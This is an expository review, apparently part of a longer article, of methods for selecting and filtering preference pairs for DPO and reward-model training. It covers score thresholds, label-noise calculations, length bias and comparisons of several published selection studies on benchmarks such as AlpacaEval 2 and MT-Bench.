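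Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers. Most received a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, while answers to the safety prompts received a number from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer was labeled chosen and the lowest-scoring was labeled rejected. If several answers tied for lowest, up to two of them were used as rejected answers, so one prompt could yield two pairs.

Pairing the best and worst of four answers widens the score gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of four differ by 2.06. Some of the extra gap is scoring error, because an answer is more likely to come first if the judge scored it too high, or last if the judge scored it too low.

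Two rules then removed weak pairs. For helpfulness, the best score had to be above 6 (a quality floor), and the gap between best and worst had to be at least 2 (the selection threshold). For safety, the best score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. These invented scores show how the rules work:

| Scores of the four answers | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 5, 5 | Helpfulness | Keep two pairs, with the 8 preferred to each 5 |
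| 9, 9, 8, 8 | Helpfulness | Drop, because the gap is only 1 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1 | Helpfulness | Drop, because the best answer is below the floor |
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | Safety | Keep one or more 5s as candidates and prefer one of them to the 4 |

The floor is needed because DPO only compares the two answers. Without it, the third prompt would train the model towards a mediocre answer because the alternative was terrible. But a floor assumes that a score of 6 means the same on every prompt, which isn't guaranteed, particularly for reward models. Together, the two rules keep only the prompts that the model answers well some of the time.

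The safety threshold can keep pairs in which both answers are safe, because the judge's instructions define grades 3, 4 and 5 as safe, with 3 meaning "safe but not useful". A pair that prefers a 4 to a 3 teaches the model to be more useful while staying safe. That may help against over-refusal, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid harm. The safety prompts contributed only 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs used for the smaller model.

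A third rule dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit length bias. This rule would drop the lightning pair from source A, because its chosen answer is more than twice as long as the rejected one. The birthday pair, with 51 words against 36, would pass this rule but fail the helpfulness threshold, because its gap of 1.7 points is too small. The rules would therefore reject both example pairs, including the one with the clearer lesson.

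The number of surviving pairs also depends on how good the model is. Both models reason before they answer, at a low, medium or high setting. From a set of Japanese school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model yielded 2,251 pairs at the low setting, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. The larger model yielded 1,328, 750 and 324. If Liu and colleagues sampled similar numbers of prompts each time, the counts probably fall because more reasoning makes all four answers correct more often, which leaves no gap between them. They also dropped very long answers, which may explain some of the drop at the high setting. They report no training run without the three rules, so we don't know how much the rules helped.

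A developer who merges several collections also needs to remove duplicates, which arise easily because popular collections include data from one another. A pair that appears three times counts three times in the loss, although the repeats add no new information.

### What an observed gap is worth

A simple statistical model shows how a threshold affects label noise. Let $T$ be the true difference in quality between two answers, and let $E$ be the scorer's error. The developer sees only their sum, $G = T + E$, and marks the answer with the higher score as chosen. Suppose $T$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are then as large, on average, as the real differences, which is pessimistic but not unreasonable for two competent answers.

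If the observed gap is $g$, the true gap follows a normal distribution with mean $g/2$ and variance $1/2$. The probability that the label is right is therefore

$$P(T > 0 \mid G = g) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g/2}{\sqrt{1/2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The mean is $g/2$ because a large observed gap can come from a large true gap or from a lucky error, and with equal variances each accounts for half of the gap on average. The same effect makes the top students in one exam do a little worse in the next. In general, the real share of the gap is $\mathrm{Var}(T)/(\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E))$, so if the errors were half as large, 80% of the gap would be real. For the birthday pair, which has an observed margin of 1.7 points, the expected true margin is 0.85 if the variances are equal.

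At an observed gap of 0.5, the true gap has an expected value of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71. That expected value is about a third of a standard deviation above zero, so the label is right 64% of the time. At an observed gap of 1, the label is right 76% of the time. At an observed gap of 2, the expected true gap is 1, which is 1.41 standard deviations above zero, and the label is right 92% of the time.

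A higher threshold keeps fewer pairs. Observed gaps have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The gap is more than 1 in either direction in 48% of pairs, but more than 2 in only 16%.

Most kept pairs lie well above the threshold, so their labels are more reliable on average than the label of a pair that just passes. Averaging the formula over all gaps above a threshold $t$ gives a share of correct labels equal to $(1 + \Phi(t/\sqrt{2}))/2$. The share of wrong labels among the kept pairs is therefore always a quarter of the share of pairs kept. The table applies this to 60,000 candidates.

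| Threshold | Share kept | Pairs kept | Label right at exactly this gap | Wrong labels among kept pairs | Average true gap of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60,000 | 50% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 43,400 | 64% | 18% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 48% | 28,800 | 76% | 12% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 16% | 9,400 | 92% | 4% | 1.32 |

A threshold of 1 halves the rate of wrong labels but discards about 31,200 pairs, about 19,700 of which had the right label. Filtering is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong label harms training more than a right one helps, or if the discarded pairs would have contributed little to training because their true gaps were small. Training experiments are needed to test whether either condition holds. Source B keeps a tenth of its candidates, which in this model would leave wrong labels in about 2.5% of the set, or 150 of the 6,000 pairs.

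However, a label can be correct in this sense and still be useless to the developer. $T$ is the difference in whatever the judge is supposed to measure, usually general quality, so a threshold does not address the credit assignment problem in the birthday pair.

### A threshold on the model's own probabilities

The gap doesn't have to come from a judge. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, used the reference model, which DPO needs in any case. They kept a pair if

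$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \ge \delta$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\delta$ is the selection threshold. The formula compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter which answer the model finds more probable. A threshold of 1 means that the typical token of one answer is at least $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable as that of the other.

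On the roughly 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as the reference, the number of available pairs fell as the threshold $\delta$ rose, steeply enough to need a logarithmic scale when plotted. The average difference between GPT-4's scores for the two answers grew, even though the filter doesn't use those scores. This is consistent with the weak correlation that Deng and colleagues found between implicit and external margins, because this filter uses the model's probabilities before DPO changes them.

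They then trained three models with DPO at different thresholds. The scores are from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Model | After SFT | All pairs | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.33 | 6.96 | 7.13 (70% kept) | 6.97 (48%) | 6.99 (21%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.55 | 7.40 | no result | 7.77 (57%) | 7.80 (31%) |
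| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.56 | 7.74 | no result | 7.88 (57%) | 7.85 (48%) |

The best threshold differed for each model, and Diwan and colleagues conclude that no single value works for all of them. A threshold of $\delta = 2$ kept 21% of the pairs for one model and 48% for another, so it would make more sense to report thresholds as the share of pairs kept.

No filtered set did worse than the full set in this table, which is useful for anyone paying for the training. But most of the gains are small for a benchmark with a machine grader, and only the two for Llama-3-8B, 0.37 and 0.40 points, look substantial. The comparison also lacks random subsets of the same size, so some of the gain could come from training on fewer pairs. The gains were largest for coding, mathematics and reasoning questions. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the models already scored highly on the other questions and had less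 room to improve. Alternatively, the kept pairs may have contained a larger share of technical prompts.

### How a threshold changes topics and styles

Applying the same threshold to all pairs tends to favor topics with larger true gaps. In a hypothetical collection, half of the pairs are arithmetic and half are tactful corrections of a user's mistake. The true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 for arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong, and 0.5 for the corrections, where both answers are often passable. The scoring error has a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2 keeps 37% of the arithmetic pairs and 7% of the corrections, which raises arithmetic's share of the data from 50% to 83%.

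The few corrections that pass are also less trustworthy, because on average only a fifth of their observed gap is real, compared with four fifths for arithmetic. A developer who filters a mixed corpus to improve tact therefore loses most of the relevant pairs and keeps many of the rest by accident. Setting a separate threshold for each topic to keep the same share of each prevents the disproportionate loss, but many of the tact pairs kept would still pass by accident.

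Scoring errors can also be systematic, because many scorers give extra credit for length, headings or a confident tone. Suppose that half of the variance of the scoring error comes from a preference for longer answers, that length is unrelated to true quality, and that everything else is as in the first calculation. Without a threshold, the chosen answer is the longer one in 67% of pairs. With a threshold of 2, it is longer in about 85%, because a pair passes a high threshold most easily when the same answer has the advantage in quality, length and random error. The same threshold reduces wrong labels from 25% to 4%, so a developer who checks only the labels will miss the increase in length bias.

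The length rule in *LLM-jp-4* limits this effect but does not remove it. If every chosen answer were 1.4 times as long as its rejected answer, every pair would pass the rule, and length alone would still identify the chosen answer. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep equal numbers of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly reward models depend on such surface features in *DynaCF*. They trained reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, rather than language models with DPO. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, an ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-4B was right in 91.3% of the easy comparisons but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface features are a poor guide. The hard score is worse than guessing. Three publicly released reward models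 scored between 46.6% and 54.9% on the hard comparisons. Developers use reward models like these to filter corpora, so a large margin between two answers can reflect a large difference in formatting.

DynaCF, their remedy, tests each pair during training. Simple rules rewrite the chosen answer without changing its content, for example by removing bullet points and headings, cutting repetition or replacing flattery with neutral wording. The current reward model scores the original and the rewritten versions. If the margin over the rejected answer changes a lot, or if the rejected answer now wins, the pair gets a high sensitivity score $s$. Its weight in the loss is then

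$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

A pair keeps nearly its full weight if its margin remains after the rewriting. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is only chance level, for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy comparisons barely changed.

When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the sensitivity scores once before training, hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, below that of the ordinary reward model. Recomputing them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and most of the benefit came from updating them frequently. They explain that an untrained reward model hasn't yet developed the shortcuts, so the early scores identify the wrong pairs. Any filter that a developer runs once, in advance, to remove shortcuts may have the same problem, though this concern applies less fully to a filter that uses a finished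 reward model, which has already developed its shortcuts. A small positive minimum weight also worked better than a minimum of zero, which suggests that even suspicious pairs contain useful information.

### UltraMix, a mixture cut from five collections

UltraMix is the largest worked example of filtering open data. Djuhera and colleagues built it from five DPO collections: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They first annotated every pair, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label each prompt's task category and grade its difficulty and writing quality, and a reward model, FsfairX, to score both answers.

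The reward model FsfairX disagreed with 20 to 30% of the labels in four of the collections (all but Code-Preference-Pairs). The normal model gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Two normal variables with correlation $r$ have the same sign with probability $1/2 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. If the original labeller and FsfairX make independent errors of equal size, agreement on 75% of pairs means that each is right about 82% of the time, so about 18% of the labels are wrong. If both favour longer answers, the true error rate is higher, because this shared bias makes them agree on some wrong labels.

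The first version of the mixture kept a pair only if its prompt was graded "good" or "excellent" and was harder than "very easy", and if FsfairX scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. The chosen answer's score also had to be above the 25th percentile of its collection, or the 80th for the coding pairs, which would otherwise have taken up too much of the mixture. Under the rules above, this is a high floor with a margin threshold of zero. After removing duplicates, many of them shared by TuluDPO and UltraFeedback, Djuhera and colleagues had 170,000 pairs. This was 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, which had given the best results of the five collections.

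They trained two models with DPO on these pairs and on TuluDPO. The 170,000 pairs gave a slightly better average than TuluDPO over 14 benchmarks, but worse results on following precise instructions (IFEval) and coding (HumanEval).

| Model and benchmark | TuluDPO | First cut (170,000 pairs) | Final UltraMix (190,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 53.96 | 54.16 | 56.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 80.35 | 79.38 | 81.13 |
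| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 67.24 | 65.61 | 69.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, average | 59.56 | 60.48 | 62.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, IFEval | 78.04 | 77.28 | 79.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HumanEval | 80.49 | 78.05 | 82.27 |

Djuhera and colleagues attribute the losses to a change in the mix of tasks, because the filter had removed many reasoning problems and requests for information. They also found that chosen answers to badly written prompts tend to get lower rewards. A minimum reward therefore removes untidy prompts even without a rule about writing quality. It could remove prompts like the birthday request, with its missing capitals and "lol", although real users often write this way.

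To repair the mixture, they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, requiring only that FsfairX agreed with the label. They then added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high rewards but prompts of "average" quality. The final UltraMix had 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. All eight models they tested scored higher on average with UltraMix than with TuluDPO, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

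The filter probably shifted the mix, but the size of the shift is less certain than the benchmark scores. Djuhera and colleagues give the share of information requests in TuluDPO as 38% in one place and 48.6% in another, compared with 28.5% after the first cut. Their figures also show the shares of mathematics and coding falling after they added 17,000 pairs on exactly those subjects, which can't be right if the recipe is as described.

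The improvement over TuluDPO looks solid, since it appears in models of different sizes and from different developers. But it is only partly an effect of cutting, because UltraMix also contains pairs from other collections that TuluDPO lacks. Djuhera and colleagues also adjusted the recipe after seeing which benchmarks had suffered, then reported results on the same benchmarks. They found that filtering by prompt quality, reward or task alone was not enough.

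## Experiments on which pairs to keep

A higher threshold removes wrong labels but also discards many correct ones, so only training runs can show whether it helps. Several groups have published such runs since 2025, and their advice seems to conflict. Some keep the pairs with the widest gap between the two answers, some keep those with the narrowest, and some prefer those in the middle. Others care more about how good the chosen answer is.

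Most of these studies train models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, often on UltraFeedback, and test them on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. A judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. Judges tend to favour long replies, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 30% is roughly 1.6 points, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence of improvement unless it recurs across models or datasets.

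### Why noise favours large margins

Deng and colleagues base their case for large margins on parameter shrinkage, their term for the way label noise reduces the weights of a fitted reward. Suppose the reward depends on one feature with a true weight of 2, and the two answers in every pair differ by 1 on that feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer should win $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of the comparisons. Now suppose the labeller misjudges each margin by +2 or −2, with equal probability. Half of the pairs then have an apparent margin of 4 and get the right label 98% of the time, while the other half have an apparent margin of 0 and get the right label 50% of the time. Overall, 74% of the labels are right, so the best-fitting weight is 1.05 instead of 2. With enough noise, the fitted weight approaches zero.

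Selecting pairs by margin counteracts this shrinkage but can overcorrect. If the developer keeps only the pairs with an apparent margin of 4, the labels are right 98% of the time and the fitted weight is 4, twice the true value. In DPO, halving all the fitted weights has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a developer could correct a uniform shrinkage by lowering $\beta$ without discarding any data. Selection is more useful when noise affects some features more than others.

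Their selection method combines two margins. The external one comes from Skywork, a public reward model. For the implicit one, they train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and compare its probabilities with those from before this training. They turn each margin $m$ into a rough probability that the label is right, using a lower limit $L$ of −2 and an upper limit $U$ that depends on the data, and then combine the two probabilities:

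$$p = \frac{\min(\max(m, L), U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.7 give a combined value of 0.84, while 0.95 and 0.1 give only 0.68. The method therefore favors pairs that both sources moderately support over pairs on which they disagree. Because of the upper limit, an exceptionally large margin gives a pair no further advantage.

In their first test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the model won, according to GPT-4. The rates for UltraFeedback are so high because the opponent was an older, weaker model than in AlpacaEval 2.

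| Pairs used for training | Forum summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest external margin | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External margin near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Most negative external margin | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
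| Most negative implicit margin | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Largest combined margin | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Pairs with a margin near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, though some of the differences were small. Pairs with strongly negative margins, where the scorer rates the rejected answer higher, did far worse. Pairs with a large margin from a single source did not reliably beat random pairs. Those with the largest implicit margins did worse than random pairs on forum summaries, and those with the largest external margins did slightly worse on dialogue.

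They then used the combined margin to select 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the data, for two versions of Llama-3-8B and two versions of UltraFeedback. Training on these pairs instead of the full set raised raw win rates by 3.6 to 4.0 points across the four settings. It raised length-controlled win rates by 1.4 to 4.1 points, with three of the four gains below 2.3. The gains over a random tenth were larger, between 4.9 and 10.1 points. With other models, the length-controlled gain over the full set ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen-2.5-14B to 8.0 for Mistral-7B. Deng and colleagues did not repeat any run, but the agreement across models and datasets partly compensates for this.

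*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a simpler measure. They divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the difference between the two answers' original ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 random pairs from each group. The smaller the difference, the lower the win rate and the more slowly the training loss fell.

### The case for small implicit gaps

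Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They reason that DPO learns little from pairs that a model already orders correctly by a wide margin. The loss weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's implicit margin, which gives 0.5 for a margin of 0 but only 0.05 for a margin of 3. The model should therefore learn more per training step from pairs with margins near zero.

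This argument has two weaknesses. First, the margins come from a public Llama-3-8B that has already had preference training, not from the model about to be trained. In the new model, every implicit margin starts at zero, so all pairs have the same weight. The argument holds only if the same pairs are later hard for the new model. Second, the selection rule keeps the tenth of pairs with the lowest signed gaps, so it selects pairs with negative gaps before those with gaps near zero. Qi and colleagues describe negative gaps as undesirable because they suggest that the label is reversed.

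Even so, the rule worked slightly better than chance. The table gives length-controlled win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, which scored 2.57 before DPO.

| Dataset | Pairs in full set | Lowest 10% by implicit gap | Random 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
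| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The selected tenth scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than a random tenth. Each gain could be due to chance, but all four were positive. The selected tenth was also clearly better than the full set on Skywork and RLHFlow, and about equal to it on the other two.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on these subsets and measured how often the models picked the better of two answers. The selected tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets but beat the full set only on SHP, by half a point. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61% with the selected tenth, 63% with a random tenth and 84% with all the data.

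Another test varied the share of SHP pairs kept. Overall reward-model accuracy was 63% after training on the pairs with the lowest 5% of gaps, 71% with the lowest 10% and 70% with the full set. The 5% subset has about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the selected tenth of Skywork, so a shortage of data probably isn't the main reason for its poor result. More likely, the lowest 5% contains many reversed or confusing labels, and the next 5% compensates for them. If so, a rule that skipped the most negative gaps and started nearer zero might work better.

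Selection also takes compute, because computing the gaps requires running two models on both answers in every pair of the full set. On Skywork, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth of them and training on that tenth took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for training on everything.

### When the gap is too wide

A developer can widen the gap between the best and worst answers, as far as the model's range allows, by sampling more answers to each prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the model being trained to sample answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. With 5 answers per prompt, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 23.8% to 45.2%. It was 46.9% with 20 answers, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The training loss reached lower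 values as the number of answers grew, so the decline in win rate could not be detected from the loss.

To find out which end of the pair was at fault, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. (This $\sigma$ is a spread and has nothing to do with the logistic function.) They marked seven positions in the distribution: the worst answer, the best answer, and the answers closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven positions allow 21 pairings, and they trained four models on each. A later experiment used 400 answers per prompt and a selection of these pairings. It gave these length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

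| Rejected answer | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: near $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| Near $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| Near $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.42 | not applicable |

When the best answer is the chosen one, any rejected answer from $\mu$ down to $\mu - 2\sigma$ gives nearly the same result, although Xiao and colleagues emphasise $\mu - 2\sigma$ as the best position. Performance drops only outside this range, when the rejected answer is either almost as good as the chosen one or the worst available.

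They attribute the drop at the bottom to overfitting and argue that a very large reward gap saturates the logistic function in the loss, leaving little to learn. But the DPO loss uses the model's own probabilities, not the reward model's scores, so a large gap in those scores can saturate the function only if the answers are also easy for the model to tell apart. This may well happen, because the worst of 400 answers could be broken in some unusual way, such as endless repetition. Learning to avoid such a failure teaches the model little about how to improve an ordinary answer.

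For practical use, the rejected answer is the worst of five random answers, and the chosen one is the best of the whole sample. The worst of five stands in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, although in a normal distribution it lies on average only $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. The flat region in the table suggests why the difference doesn't matter much. With this rule, win rates generally improved as the sample grew from 5 to 200, though one of the four models' win rates dropped slightly at the end.

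*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data* (2026) also favours the middle range, but it ranks pairs by their estimated effect on the trained model. It uses an influence function, which estimates how training on a single pair changes the loss on separate validation data. In the simplest version, one small training step on a pair $z$ changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

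where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on that pair and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A pair helps if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the validation gradient. This is closer to what a developer wants to know than any margin is, but the answer depends on the validation data. A pair about birthday parties may improve general chat and do nothing for the correction of false beliefs.

### How good the chosen answer is

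A margin only measures a difference, so it treats a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones alike. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the gap. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers in the data and $\pi_l$ that of rejected answers. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

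$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$. The trained model then reproduces the chosen answers, so it can't do better than them. Changing the rejected answers has little effect if it changes $\pi_l$ only where chosen answers are rare, since the ratio is small there anyway.

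The usual values of $\beta$ are much smaller, and with them DPO can make a feature much more common than it is in the chosen answers. Suppose answers differ only in whether they open with "No", which 60% of the chosen answers, 40% of the rejected ones and half of the reference model's do. The ratio favours "No" by a factor of $1.5 / 0.667 = 2.25$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises this to the tenth power, giving odds of about 3,300 to 1. At the minimum of the loss, the model would open nearly every answer with "No", although 40% of the chosen answers don't. Developers stop training long before this point, but training still pushes the model towards it.

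In experiments that support their main claim, Pan and colleagues found that performance changed little when they kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. Performance consistently improved when they kept the rejected answers fixed and improved the chosen ones, and also when they improved both while holding the quality gap constant. The small effect of rejected-answer quality agrees with the part of Xiao and colleagues' results where rejected answers of quite different quality worked about equally well. The delta learning hypothesis puts more weight on the contrast between answers, holding that a model can still learn from the difference between two weak ones.

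Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, combined quality and spread in one selection rule. They used 19,579 UltraFeedback prompts with four answers each. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to every prompt, and they scored each of the four answers by how similar its meaning was to the reference. They set aside the third of the prompts whose scores varied most, then split the rest in half by average score.

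The experiments trained models with either DPO or SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token. The table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval for Llama-3-8B.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Random third | 13.47 | 4.90 |
| High variance | 8.59 | 4.23 |
| Low variance, low average | 11.55 | 5.17 |
| Low variance, high average | 17.73 | 25.24 |
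| Full set | 18.19 | 17.54 |

With DPO, the low-variance, high-average third nearly matched the full set and beat a random third by about four points. Three repeated runs gave the same order. (Lee and colleagues describe these runs as SimPO, but the figures match their DPO results.) High average quality seems to account for the gain, because choosing pairs at random from the whole low-variance part gave a win rate of 13.73, about the same as a random third of the full set. With Mistral-7B, DPO showed no such advantage, and all four subsets scored between 6.7 and 7.2.

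The SimPO results are harder to trust, although they look more impressive. Selecting the third with the highest average quality, ignoring variance, scored 4.82, compared with 25.24 for the combined rule. These two subsets should overlap considerably, because four answers that all score very highly can't vary much. A 20-point difference between similar subsets suggests that the SimPO runs were very sensitive to something other than the selection rule. The differences on the two other benchmarks were smaller, at 8 and 11 points.

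### A different loss for hard pairs

All the selection rules so far treat a pair that harms DPO as useless. Pang and colleagues object that the harm may come from the loss rather than the pair. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, DPO can lower the probability of both (likelihood displacement), even if the chosen one is good. SFT on the chosen answer alone avoids this because it can only raise that answer's probability.

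Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest rating difference to the smallest. It applies DPO to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then SFT to the chosen answers of the rest. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fell below this threshold. They report better results than with plain DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks with machine judges, with the largest gains in length-controlled win rate. They note that the SFT stage counteracts the tendency towards overly long replies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shorter replies and not from anything special about hard pairs (those with close ratings). A comparison with SFT on the chosen answers of 7,387 easy pairs would test this.

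### How much of the conflict is real

The table compares the selection rules. Differences are in percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled except in the row for Lee and colleagues.

| Study | Pairs favoured | Type of margin | Share kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Largest margin | External and implicit combined | 10% | 1.4 to 4.1 above the full set (Llama-3-8B) |
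| Qi and colleagues | Lowest signed gap | Implicit, from another model | 10% | 0.0 to 2.4 above the full set |
| Xiao and colleagues | Best answer against one near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | External, relative to each prompt | One pair from 400 answers | 7.1 above best against worst of 400 |
| Lee and colleagues | Low variance, high average | External, without a sign | 33% | 0.5 below the full set with DPO, 7.7 above with SimPO (Llama-3-8B) |
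| Pan and colleagues | Best chosen answers | None | No fixed share | Improves with the chosen answer, changes little with the rejected one |
| Pang and colleagues | Large gaps for DPO, small gaps for SFT | External, from the original ratings | 100% | Better than DPO on three benchmarks |

The disagreement over large and middle margins is mostly about wording. In a normal distribution, the best and worst of five answers differ by $2.3\sigma$ on average. The pairing that did best for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 answers, $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu - 2\sigma$, has a gap of $4\sigma$, so this "middle" gap is wider than the one developers usually get. Only the gap between the best and worst of several hundred answers, about $6\sigma$, was too wide. The method of Deng and colleagues also avoids extremes, since it gives no extra credit to margins above its upper limit. Gaps near zero worked poorly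 with DPO in both studies and in the experiments by Pang and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues' preference for low variance conflicts less with this than it seems to. Variance measures how far apart two answers' scores are but not which is higher, so a high-variance pair can have a label that contradicts its scores. Such pairs were more common in the high-variance and low-average regions. A pair can have a large positive margin only if the scorer agrees with the label. Contradictory labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the high-variance third did no better than a random third when Lee and colleagues ran SimPO with a map based on GPT-4's own UltraFeedback scores, which came from the same source as the labels.

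The results for small implicit gaps are harder to reconcile. External and implicit margins are only weakly correlated, so a pair with a small implicit gap often has a large external one, and both kinds of selection could keep it. But Deng and colleagues tested implicit margins separately. On UltraFeedback, a model trained on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins won only 37% of comparisons, compared with 83% for random pairs, whereas training on the lowest tenth in the study by Qi and colleagues did slightly better than training on random pairs. The experiments differ in the share of pairs kept (3% against 10%), the size of the trained model, and the model used to measure the gaps. Deng and colleagues used a model trained on 2,000 of the same UltraFeedback pairs, so a negative margin meant that the pair contradicted the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model with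 different preference training, so its disagreement with a label may be weaker evidence that the label is wrong.

How hard a pair is can depend to some extent on the model, since a model that already corrects false beliefs learns little from a pair that teaches it to. But the evidence suggests that models often agree on which pairs are hard. Implicit margins from two Llama models of different sizes were strongly correlated. When Qi and colleagues measured the gaps with Llama, Gemma and Tulu models in turn, the resulting reward models had accuracies within about one point of each other. Differences between models therefore seem too small to explain the opposite advice on which pairs to keep.

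Some of the apparent gains may come from longer replies, which can raise benchmark win rates. In three of the four main comparisons by Deng and colleagues, adjusting the win rate for length cut the selected pairs' advantage over the full set by about half or more. In a separate experiment with repeated rounds of DPO, however, their selected pairs gave higher win rates and slightly shorter replies by the final round, so length can't explain that result. Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of length by selecting the longest tenth of Skywork. This raised reward-model accuracy by 1.1 points over random selection, compared with 4.0 points for their own rule.

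A larger concern for reducing sycophancy is that general chat benchmarks hardly test for it. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out hard pairs worsened results on trustworthiness tasks. A direct test would sort pairs into four groups by whether the external and implicit margins are each large or small. Training the same model separately on an equal number of pairs from each group, then testing it on chat and false beliefs, would show which margin matters for each purpose.

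### What follows for template pairs

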